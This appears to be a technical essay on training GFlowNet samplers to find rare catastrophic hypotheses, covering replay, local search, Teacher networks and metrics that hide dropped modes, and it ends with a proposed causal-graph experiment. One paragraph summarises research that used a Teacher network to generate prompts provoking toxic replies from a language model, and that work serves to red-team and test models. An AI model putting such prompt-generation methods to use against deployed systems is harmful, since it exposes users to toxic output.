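Reward-prioritised replay reuses high-reward examples more often than others. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) proposed it because GFlowNets tended to sample low-reward objects too often, even after tens of thousands of training rounds. This is reasonable when the goal is to design better molecules, but a safety check has different requirements.

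In the reactor example, C earns a hundred times the reward of E, so a buffer that selects examples in proportion to reward would replay C a hundred times as often as E. A small buffer makes the problem worse. Suppose the network has found the ten variants of C from earlier, one for each impurity, and the buffer keeps only the twelve hypotheses with the highest rewards. It then holds D, B and the ten variants of C, and discards E if the network finds it.

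*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models trained as GFlowNets. Training covers a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and repeatedly reinforcing that fraction makes the distribution collapse. To counter this, the paper selects examples for the buffer with a rule that gives less value to an example if it resembles those already chosen. In the reactor example, such a rule would drop some of the ten impurities to make room for E. The paper reports better coverage and a closer match to the target. A developer could also reserve part of the buffer for each known kind of harm.

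Another option is to replay the examples with the highest loss. This suits rare catastrophes because their loss rises when the network begins to forget them. Kim and colleagues found that favouring high rewards worked better on the grids, but favouring high loss worked better on their larger biochemical tasks and on two tests with continuous quantities.

*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) deals with early finds in two ways. First, a separate search method fills the buffer before training begins, so the first examples do not depend on what the network samples. Second, the training procedure resets the network's parameters partway through but keeps the buffer and the estimate of K. The reset network can then learn from all the stored examples without the bias it had acquired from the earliest ones.

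### Searching near known cases

Local search starts from a known hypothesis and looks for better ones nearby. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) introduced a version intended to steer training towards high rewards. It repeats three steps:

1. Take a finished hypothesis and remove some of its pieces.
2. Let the network complete the remainder again.
3. Accept or reject the new hypothesis according to a rule, such as accepting it only if its reward is higher.

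The hypotheses found this way depend on the starting point. In the reactor example, removing the last choice from D leaves "an equipment fault", from which the network can reach only B or D again. Removing the last choice from C leaves "a chemical fault", which can lead to the missing hypothesis E. But E has a hundredth of C's reward, so a rule that accepts only higher rewards would reject it. Accepting hypotheses with a high loss, or storing every new one that passes a minimum plausibility and harm score, would be better for finding rare catastrophes.

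For numerical quantities, the search can follow the slope of the target. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) refines the whole buffer this way, but infrequently, so the search adds little computation. It then draws a stored sample, runs the generation process backwards from it, and trains on the resulting path. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) uses a similar buffer for 80% of the training examples in most experiments, on the grounds that a sampler is very unlikely to explore modes it has not discovered.

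Explanations built from discrete pieces have no gradient to follow, so *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adapts the approach by applying several Markov chain steps to each stored sample. It also tests a buffer that selects samples by importance weight. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) instead gets its training paths from sequential Monte Carlo.

Kim and colleagues measured the benefit of local search on a test with 32 numerical unknowns, in which 16 independent two-way choices create 65,536 modes. Their measure is an upper bound on the logarithm of the total reward, calculated from samples of the true target. It rises well above the correct value if the sampler neglects modes.

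| Training method | Upper bound (correct value 164.7) |
|---|---|
| Own draws only | 427.9 |
| Replay favouring high loss | 210.4 |
| The same, with local search | 169.0 |
| The Teacher | 165.8 |

Local search closed most of the remaining gap. But all the modes in this test are rearrangements of the same 16 choices, and the search could use the slope of the target. Neither condition would hold for an unfamiliar catastrophe that shares no pieces with the known ones.

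### A second network that looks for errors

The Teacher is a second GFlowNet that supplies training examples to the main sampler, called the Student. Kim and colleagues reward it for hypotheses on which the Student has a high loss. In the notation used here, with d for the quantity inside the square of the Student's loss, the Teacher's log reward is

log [ε + w × d²] + α × log R(h)

The weight w is 20 if the Student draws the path too rarely and 1 if it draws it too often. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite, and α sets how strongly the Teacher also favours hypotheses with a high reward of their own. The program estimates the first term from a single path to the hypothesis, and using up to ten paths made little difference.

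For the collapsed reactor sampler, w × d² is about 6,900 for C and close to zero for A, B and D, so with α at 0 a well-trained Teacher would mostly sample the chemical faults. As the Student learns to sample them too, their loss falls and the Teacher's sampling shifts towards other errors. If both networks trained perfectly, the Student would sample from the target distribution and the Teacher would sample in proportion to the reward raised to the power α.

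The Teacher doesn't need a stored example of a mode, because it can generalise from errors on similar hypotheses. But it has to sample some related hypotheses before it has errors to learn from. An untrained Teacher would choose a chemical fault in a third of its draws and find C immediately, but in a realistic space of explanations, almost all of its early draws would be nonsense.

On the grids, half of the training examples came from the Teacher and half from the Student. The Teacher found more high-reward cells than any other method compared. On the largest grid in the table, it found twice as many as reward-prioritised replay. On a grid with 68.5 billion cells, it found 21, compared with 11 for random choices and 4 for on-policy training. The methods used the same number of reward calculations, but training two networks takes extra computation and storage.

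Finding a mode during training does not mean that the finished sampler draws it correctly. On the four-dimensional grid with side 32, the Teacher raised the number of modes found from 17 to 247, but the measured distance between the Student and the target hardly changed (1.634 compared with 1.635, in units of 10⁻⁶).

The choice of α matters for rare catastrophes. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 on the same grid cut the number of cells found from 247 to 86. But on a DNA design task, 0.5 worked much better than 0, probably because most high-loss sequences there were not worth finding. For reactor hypotheses C and E, which have the same loss, an α of 0.5 would make the Teacher favour C by a factor of ten.

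Kim and colleagues also tried the Teacher on prompts that provoke toxic replies from a language model. The reward combined how natural a prompt was with how toxic the reply was, much like the product of plausibility and harm. The Teacher gave slightly more varied and more successful prompts than a GFlowNet with a replay buffer. The improvement is encouraging but modest, and the average difference between prompts is a poor guide to whether a whole type of attack is missing. Kim and colleagues warn that in much larger spaces the Teacher may collapse onto a few of the modes that the Student misses.

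Dall'Antonia and colleagues criticise rewards that combine the Student's loss with the target's reward, because the two measure different things and the combination can make the Teacher revisit hypotheses the Student has already learned. Their exploring network is designed to avoid these hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it compares the actual reward with the reward implied by the main sampler, which is K times the sampler's probability of drawing that hypothesis. If the implied reward is at least a set fraction of the actual one, the exploring network should never draw the hypothesis. It samples the rest in proportion to their reward raised to a power.

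With a fraction of one half, the collapsed reactor sampler would have A, B and D on the list to avoid. A perfect exploring network would then draw C 99% of the time and E 1% of the time, or 91% and 9% if it used the square root of the reward. The main sampler trains on draws from both networks. Dall'Antonia and colleagues report that this method finds varied high-reward objects faster than earlier methods on tasks such as designing peptides. But the exploring network learns from its own draws with some random choices added, so it can still fail to discover a distant mode.

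### Several samplers that divide the space

A developer could train several samplers, so that a mode is lost only if all of them miss it. This works only if the samplers miss different modes, but networks trained separately on the same reward often settle on the same easy-to-find modes.

*Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) trains samplers one after another, each on the probability that the earlier ones have left uncovered. This is meant to counter a feedback loop in which a network that finds an easy mode collects more examples there, while paths to harder modes become rarer and contribute smaller corrections. According to the paper, off-policy examples weaken the loop but still give rarely visited regions too little training.

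Younis and colleagues train their networks in parallel. A classifier divides each hypothesis among the networks in shares that add up to 1. Each network then trains on the ordinary reward multiplied by its share. If all the networks reach their targets, drawing from each in proportion to its learned K recovers the original target exactly. In the version that performed best, each network also sends the others examples that belong to their regions.

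They compared the methods using a fixed total of 262 million paths, so adding networks meant less training for each. One task was to design wheat genotypes that carry a desired combination of gene variants. With 64 networks, the version that exchanges examples found 39% of the 1,024 best combinations, compared with 31% for independent networks and 20% for the usual way of training a single network on many machines. However, in a timing test on a grid, exchanging examples made each training step take about twice as long as with independent networks.

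Even the best result is poor. With the paper's parameters, a genotype consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives only about a million possibilities. Listing them all would find every combination with less than half a percent of the budget. The combinations differ in reward, so even a perfect sampler would draw some of them rarely. E is rare in the reactor for the same reason.

Dividing the space does not solve the problem of finding a first example either. On a grid with a few tiny, widely separated modes, none of the methods improved as the number of networks grew. Only one method found every mode, and only with eight networks or fewer. It used an evolutionary search that randomly changed the networks' parameters.

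### Starting from catastrophes written by people

The most direct way to give the network an example of a mode is to write one. An engineer who suspects a second reaction could write down hypothesis E, and the program would turn it into a training path:

1. Take the finished hypothesis apart, one piece at a time, choosing each removal according to the backward probabilities.
2. Reverse the sequence, which gives one way of building the hypothesis.
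3. Calculate the trajectory balance loss on that path and update the network as usual.

If a hypothesis has five parts that can go in any order, the program can remove them in a different order each time, so one written example gives up to 120 training paths.

If the collapsed reactor sampler draws E once in 10 billion draws, on-policy training will almost certainly never correct this. The written example of E immediately produces a loss of about 344, and the update makes the network more likely to choose a chemical fault first and then a second reaction. C begins with the same first choice, so the network may start drawing C too, even without a written example of it. The written examples don't make a catastrophe more likely in this way if it shares no pieces with them.

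A person who writes these examples does not need to judge how probable they are. The reward still contains the prior, the likelihood and the harm score, so training with trajectory balance makes the network sample a far-fetched hypothesis rarely, however often it appears in training. Conventional imitation training would instead make the network produce the written catastrophes about as often as they occur in its training data. A developer can therefore include many speculative examples, although too many will take up training time and make the network less accurate elsewhere. If the prior or harm score is wrong, the reward will be wrong too.

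Whitammer and colleagues list backward paths from given objects as one of the typical sources for off-policy training, but their experiments do not test examples written by people. How far a sampler would generalise from catastrophes people have written down to ones they have not is therefore unknown. To find out, a developer would have to withhold some written examples from training and check whether the network learns to sample those catastrophes anyway.

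## Measuring which catastrophic hypotheses were found

A developer who withholds some catastrophic hypotheses from training needs a way to tell whether the finished sampler draws them. The usual scores average over many hypotheses, so they can be excellent even if the sampler misses a rare one.

### The cost of a dropped hypothesis

Suppose a reactor sampler matches the harm-tilted target exactly, except that it never draws the second reaction (E) and spreads E's 0.5% over the other four hypotheses. If m is the target probability of whatever a sampler drops in this way, its reverse KL divergence is

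−log(1 − m)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. It is about 0.005 nats for dropping E and about 0.27 nats for dropping the faulty thermometer (D). The table compares this measure with other common scores.

| Score | E dropped | D dropped | E drawn once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | 0.06 |
| Total variation | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
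| Effective sample size | 100% | 100% | almost always 100% |
| Recall of the five hypotheses | 80% | 80% | almost always 80% |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is the share of probability in the wrong place. The effective sample size is the share of the sampler's draws that remain useful after importance weighting. It stays at 100% because the sampler draws the four remaining hypotheses in the right proportions, so all the weights are equal.

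The forward KL is infinite whenever the sampler gives zero probability to something in the target, so it is the same whether the sampler has lost E or D. However, neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero. If the sampler draws E once in 100 million draws instead of once in 189, the forward KL is only 0.06 nats. The same fault in D would make it 3.8 nats.

How much a low training loss reveals depends on the training examples. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove that the forward and reverse KL together are at most

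c × √(2 × coverage factor × loss)

For trajectory balance, c is at most 2, and the loss is half the average squared error over the training examples. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, across all paths, of a path's share of the disagreement between sampler and target to its share of the training examples. For the collapsed sampler that draws the impurity (C) once in 100 million draws, the loss on its own draws is about 0.000002, but the coverage factor is about 50 million. The bound is 14 nats, and the actual sum is about 10. If the training examples could never include C, the factor would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

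### Comparing with an exact target

When the hypothesis space is small enough, a computer can calculate every hypothesis's target probability and the sampler's probability of drawing it. Researchers then usually report the total variation distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Both measures weight errors by probability, so a rare hypothesis barely affects them. In the causal-graph experiment of Whitammer and colleagues, the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence for five variables was 0.0005. A sampler could get that score by missing graphs that together hold roughly 0.1% of the target probability and fitting the rest perfectly.

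The full list of probabilities is more useful than the average. Dividing the sampler's probability for each hypothesis by the target probability gives 0 for E if the sampler has dropped it, however rare E is. This calculation assumes the reward is correct, so it cannot reveal an error in the prior, the likelihood or the harm score.

### The probability of a planted catastrophe

A developer can calculate the sampler's probability for a single hypothesis without waiting for the sampler to draw it. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, use the formula

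probability of drawing h = average of F(path) / B(path)

The average is over paths generated by taking h apart at random according to the backward probabilities. If only one path leads to h, a single calculation gives the exact answer. If there are a few hundred, the developer can add up F(path) over all of them. For longer explanations, the developer can estimate the answer from a random sample of paths, but the estimate tends to be too low if most of the probability comes from a few paths that the sample misses.

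This lets researchers write down a catastrophic hypothesis, keep it out of training and then calculate the probability that the sampler gives it. The target probability depends on the total reward, which is unknown in a large space, but the target ratio between two hypotheses' probabilities depends only on their own rewards. E's reward is a hundredth of C's, so the sampler should draw E a hundredth as often. If the calculated ratio is one in a billion, the sampler has missed E relative to C. The test covers only catastrophes that somebody has thought of, and a sampler that has lost both E and C could still have the right ratio.

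da Silva and colleagues apply the same idea to whole batches. Their measure, flow consistency in subgraphs, takes a small batch of hypotheses and rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each set adds up to 1 within the batch. It then calculates the total variation between them and averages over many batches. In tests on generating sets and sequences, its rank correlations with the true total variation were 0.99 and 0.90, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

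The measure is zero only for a perfect sampler, provided that every possible batch could be selected. In practice, da Silva and colleagues take the batches from paths sampled by a fixed policy, and the result depends on which policy they use. For the reactor sampler without E, the average over all pairs of hypotheses is 0.016, three times the total variation, but the result is exactly zero if the batches come from that sampler's own draws. A safety check should therefore include planted catastrophes in the batches.

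Some errors come from the network's design, and more training examples cannot fix them. da Silva and colleagues show that standard graph neural networks, which are often used to build graphs, cannot distinguish certain additions to a graph and must give them equal probability. In their example, two graphs had rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network drew them equally often throughout training. A version that also used the graph each addition would produce learned the correct proportions.

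### Counting known modes

Recall is the fraction of known modes that appear among the sampler's draws. It counts rare and common modes equally, which suits a search for catastrophes. But it depends on the number of draws. Even a perfect harm-tilted sampler misses E in about 35% of batches of 200. For a task with a complete list of correct answers, *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* also reports a corrected recall, which divides by the number of draws or the number of answers, whichever is smaller. This avoids penalising a sampler for having too few draws to produce every answer, but it does not account for some answers being rarer than others.

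Recall also doesn't measure whether a sampler draws each hypothesis at the correct rate. A sampler that draws E at a tenth of the correct rate still has a 65% chance of including it in 2,000 draws, and E then counts as found. *CADMA* (2026) identifies a similar problem in coverage scores of the kind used for failure sampling, where regions with too few generated examples still count as covered. The paper separates out the part of the score that comes from these regions.

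*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) argues for measuring how accurately a sampler recovers the known probability of each mode. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) combines the errors across modes into one figure, the total variation between the observed and correct mode probabilities, using 8,192 draws. That figure would again hide E, so the relative error should be reported separately for each rare mode. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) reports a relative error, but for the larger of two modes, using 4,096 draws. E would appear about 22 times in 4,096 draws, and chance alone would give a typical relative error of about 21%.

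Recent GFlowNets still miss modes on simple tests. In *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), the new methods found 24 or 25 of the 36 modes in the Rings benchmark, while the baselines found 16. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) evaluates the fit to the target and the discovery of high-reward modes separately, which is sensible because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

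da Silva and colleagues demonstrate this with two GFlowNet variants trained without a constraint that correct sampling requires. During training, both found far more high-reward objects than ordinary trajectory balance did. They also scored 100% on a popular accuracy measure, which divides the average reward of the draws by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 100%. Trajectory balance scored between 81% and 97%, although it was the only one of the three that learned the right distribution. A reactor sampler that drew nothing but C would also score 100%.

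### Bounds on the normalising constant

The total reward of all hypotheses, the normalising constant that K is meant to learn, gives another test. It uses the quantity whose variance can serve as a training loss, because a perfect sampler gives the same value on every path:

log w = log R(h) + log B(path) − log F(path)

For an imperfect sampler, averaging log w over its own draws gives a lower bound on the log of the total reward, which is too low by the reverse KL over paths. Averaging over draws from the true target gives an upper bound, which is too high by the forward KL. If only one path leads to each hypothesis, the first table gives the size of both gaps. The lower bound's gap of 0.005 nats is easy to mistake for sampling noise. The upper bound is more sensitive to the fault, but it requires draws from the target, and if those draws don't include E, it doesn't reveal the fault either.

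*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a dozen samplers on numerical targets and concluded that the lower bound and similar estimates are poorly suited to detecting lost modes. One target was a distribution over images of clothing, with 784 numbers per image and ten types of clothing as the modes. The paper's coverage score is 0 if all draws belong to one type and 1 if they are spread equally over all ten.

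| Sampler | Coverage score | Error in log normalising constant, from its own draws | Upper bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve (MFVI) | 0.00 | 34 | 939 |
| Mixture of bell curves (GMMVI) | 0.22 | 8 | 595 |
| Normalising flow with annealing (FAB) | 0.35 | 351 | 394 |
| Diffusion sampler (GBS) | 0.62 | 1,495 | 706 |
| Diffusion sampler (DDS) | 0.62 | 1,580 | 3,925 |

The two samplers with the worst coverage estimated the constant best. The upper bound was also misleading because it ranked the mixture of bell curves ahead of both diffusion samplers. Blessing and colleagues explain that the bound is looser for methods that generate a sample in many steps, so it is unreliable for comparing different kinds of sampler. The diffusion samplers that avoided mode collapse on this target also produced low-quality images.

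The coverage score assumes that all modes are equally common. In the reactor example, if each hypothesis counts as a mode, a perfect harm-tilted sampler would score 0.72, and one that never draws E would score 0.70. Blessing and colleagues describe a variant for unequal modes in an appendix. They also found that good coverage in low dimensions may not carry over to higher ones. On a mixture of 40 bell curves, every method except the one that fits a single bell curve covered all the modes in two dimensions, but in 50 or 200 dimensions only the diffusion samplers avoided mode collapse.

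### Lost modes and wrong proportions

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, explains why such scores fail by splitting the missing probability between modes that the sampler never reaches and modes it reaches too rarely. The effective sample size cannot detect the probability missing from unreached modes. Xu built a target with eight modes and a sampler that reproduced one of them exactly. The sampler's effective sample size was about 99%, although it missed 87% of the target. Trained networks that covered two of the eight modes scored between 91% and 97% while missing 78% to 87% of the target. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the effective sample size was above 97% but coverage was only about half.

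Comparing normalising constants has the opposite weakness. If a sampler never reaches some modes, its estimate of the constant will on average be the true value times the probability of the modes it does reach. The collapsed reactor sampler estimated the predictive harm as 0.88% instead of 1.89%, so comparison with a reliable reference would show that about 53% of the target is missing. But if a sampler reaches every mode in the wrong proportions, its estimate is still correct on average, and the comparison doesn't detect the error. Xu constructed 12 such samplers, with up to 64% of the probability misplaced, and the comparison showed nothing missing in any of them.

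Both faults can occur in the same kind of network. One version of a diffusion-type sampler reached only one of 32 modes and missed 57% of the target. Another version, trained with a different gradient limit, reached all 32 but still misplaced 56%.

The reference value can also be wrong. *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026) found that the standard method, which moves through a series of tempered distributions, gave systematically biased estimates on targets with several modes. A harm-tilted target would often have several modes too.

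### Estimating what remains unseen

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that a sampler's next draw will be a hypothesis it has not yet produced. If n₁ hypotheses appeared exactly once in N draws, the estimate is n₁ / N. For example, if 30 hypotheses appeared once in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 3%. This helps in deciding whether to keep drawing, and it requires only the draws.

However, the estimate describes the sampler's own distribution, not the target. In 1,000 draws from a reactor sampler that never produces E, each of the other four hypotheses would appear many times. The estimate would correctly be zero, because the sampler has nothing new to produce, but E would still be missing.

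Xu's own check avoids this problem by searching for modes separately from the sampler. It starts many searches from random points, estimates the probability around each mode they find, and compares this with how often the sampler lands there. On three test targets, it usually estimated the missing probability accurately, using 3% to 10% as much computation as training. It also applies a Good–Turing-style test to the search itself, which marks the result as doubtful if modes that only one search reached hold much of the probability. Two further tests check whether longer searches find more. Of 60 runs, 16 passed all three tests, and 15 of those gave accurate estimates. In the remaining run, the search had found only some of the modes.

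The check uses slopes and curvatures, so it does not apply directly to explanations built from discrete pieces. A developer could still run a separate search for plausible, harmful hypotheses and calculate the sampler's probability for each one it finds. But any such search can miss some hypotheses too. Xu shows that R searches can easily miss a mode that each has less than a 1/R chance of reaching, however probable the mode is. He also tested the search on a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. At high temperatures, the arrangements found by 500 searches accounted for only about 3% of the estimated probability, because the most probable arrangements were not the easiest to find.

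Xu also proves that a limited number of queries can never certify that no part of the continuous targets he studies has been missed. A developer can be sure of this in a finite space by checking every hypothesis, which is the reason to start with a space small enough to enumerate.

### A proposed test

The proposed experiment would use the 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five labelled nodes as its hypotheses. Each graph is a causal explanation in which the nodes are variables, the arrows show which variables directly affect others, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, already includes this kind of task, with 100 observations in each dataset and a known exact posterior.

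Causal graphs suit a safety test because, as Deleu points out, several graphs can fit the data equally well and still imply very different causal conclusions, so picking one arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions. For example, pump speed may affect pressure, or pressure may affect pump speed. Both graphs can explain their correlation, but only the first predicts that changing the pump's speed will change the pressure.

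The proposed action sets the first variable, pump speed, to a new value. Harm occurs when the fifth variable, pressure, exceeds a limit. In these models, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The effect along one route is the product of the weights on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over all routes. The harm score s is the probability of exceeding the limit after the action, averaged over the weights that are plausible given the data. The experimenters calculate it once for each graph, so it has no simulation noise.

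Of the 16 possible routes from the first variable to the fifth, one is direct, three go through one other variable, six through two and six through three. Graphs with a harm score of at least 0.5 belong to the same catastrophic mode if the same route contributes most of the effect. The experimenters should choose datasets for which several modes each have between 0.01% and 5% of the harm-tilted target.

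The main experiment tries every combination of these settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Plausibility exponent a | 0.8, 1 |
| Harm exponent b | 1, 2 |
| Plain posterior's share λ | 0, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Source of training examples | own draws; 5% random choices; random choices and replay; random choices, replay and written catastrophes |
| Harm score used in training | correct; zero for one route |

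This makes 96 combinations, or 480 runs on five datasets. Because the space is enumerable, the experimenters can calculate each mixture exactly instead of estimating λ's effect through a constant. The baseline is a plain posterior sampler trained with each source of examples. Varying the source separately matters because *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training. Otherwise, the effect of changing the examples could be mistaken for the effect of changing the exponents.

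Equal compute needs a strict definition, since an ordinary training run could score all 29,281 graphs. Each run should get the same number of updates and score at most 3,000 different graphs, about a tenth of the space, counting any written examples. After that, it may train only on graphs it has already scored. The experimenters should measure recall at several points during training. *GFlowState* (2026) describes a run in which a GFlowNet on a small grid began with one of four modes, found a second after about 4,500 iterations and found the last two after about 5,000. Its recall would have been 25% at 4,000 iterations and 100% at 6,000.

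For each catastrophic mode, the program adds up the sampler's exact probabilities for its graphs, which gives a total f. The recall in 100 draws is then

1 − (1 − f)^100

The same formula with the target's probability gives the recall of a perfect sampler. Reporting this alongside the trained sampler's recall separates the effect of the target from the effect of training. If a mode has 1% of the target's probability, a perfect sampler finds it 63% of the time. A trained sampler with f = 0.1% finds it 10% of the time, and the difference comes from training. If a new exponent lowers the perfect sampler's recall, that drop comes from the choice of target.

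In every run, the experimenters keep one catastrophic route out of the written examples and the replay buffer. The network may still train on graphs containing that route if it samples them itself. Some withheld routes should share arrows with the written examples and others should share none. If recall is high only for routes that share arrows, the sampler is recombining familiar arrows, and a list of known accidents would give little protection against an unfamiliar one.

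The runs with wrong harm scores test for a different kind of failure. In half the runs, training scores every graph in one catastrophic mode as harmless, using one in a million instead of zero to keep the logarithm finite. The final measurement uses the correct scores. Suppose this mode has 1% of the plain posterior. A perfect sampler would almost never draw it with λ at 0, but would include it in 39% of batches of 100 with λ at 0.5. A trained sampler that does much worse at λ = 0.5 has failed to learn the plain part of the mixture. A second version should give a high score to a harmless group of graphs, to measure how many real catastrophes the sampler misses because of the false alarms.

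Harm-tilted training would pass if it found more of the withheld modes than the plain sampler at equal compute, including the rarest. If it raised recall only for modes that the plain sampler already draws often, it would add little to an ordinary safety check. A pass on five nodes would be weak evidence that the method works in larger spaces. Six nodes allow 3,781,503 graphs. A computer can still enumerate them, but 3,000 scored graphs would cover less than 0.1% of them.
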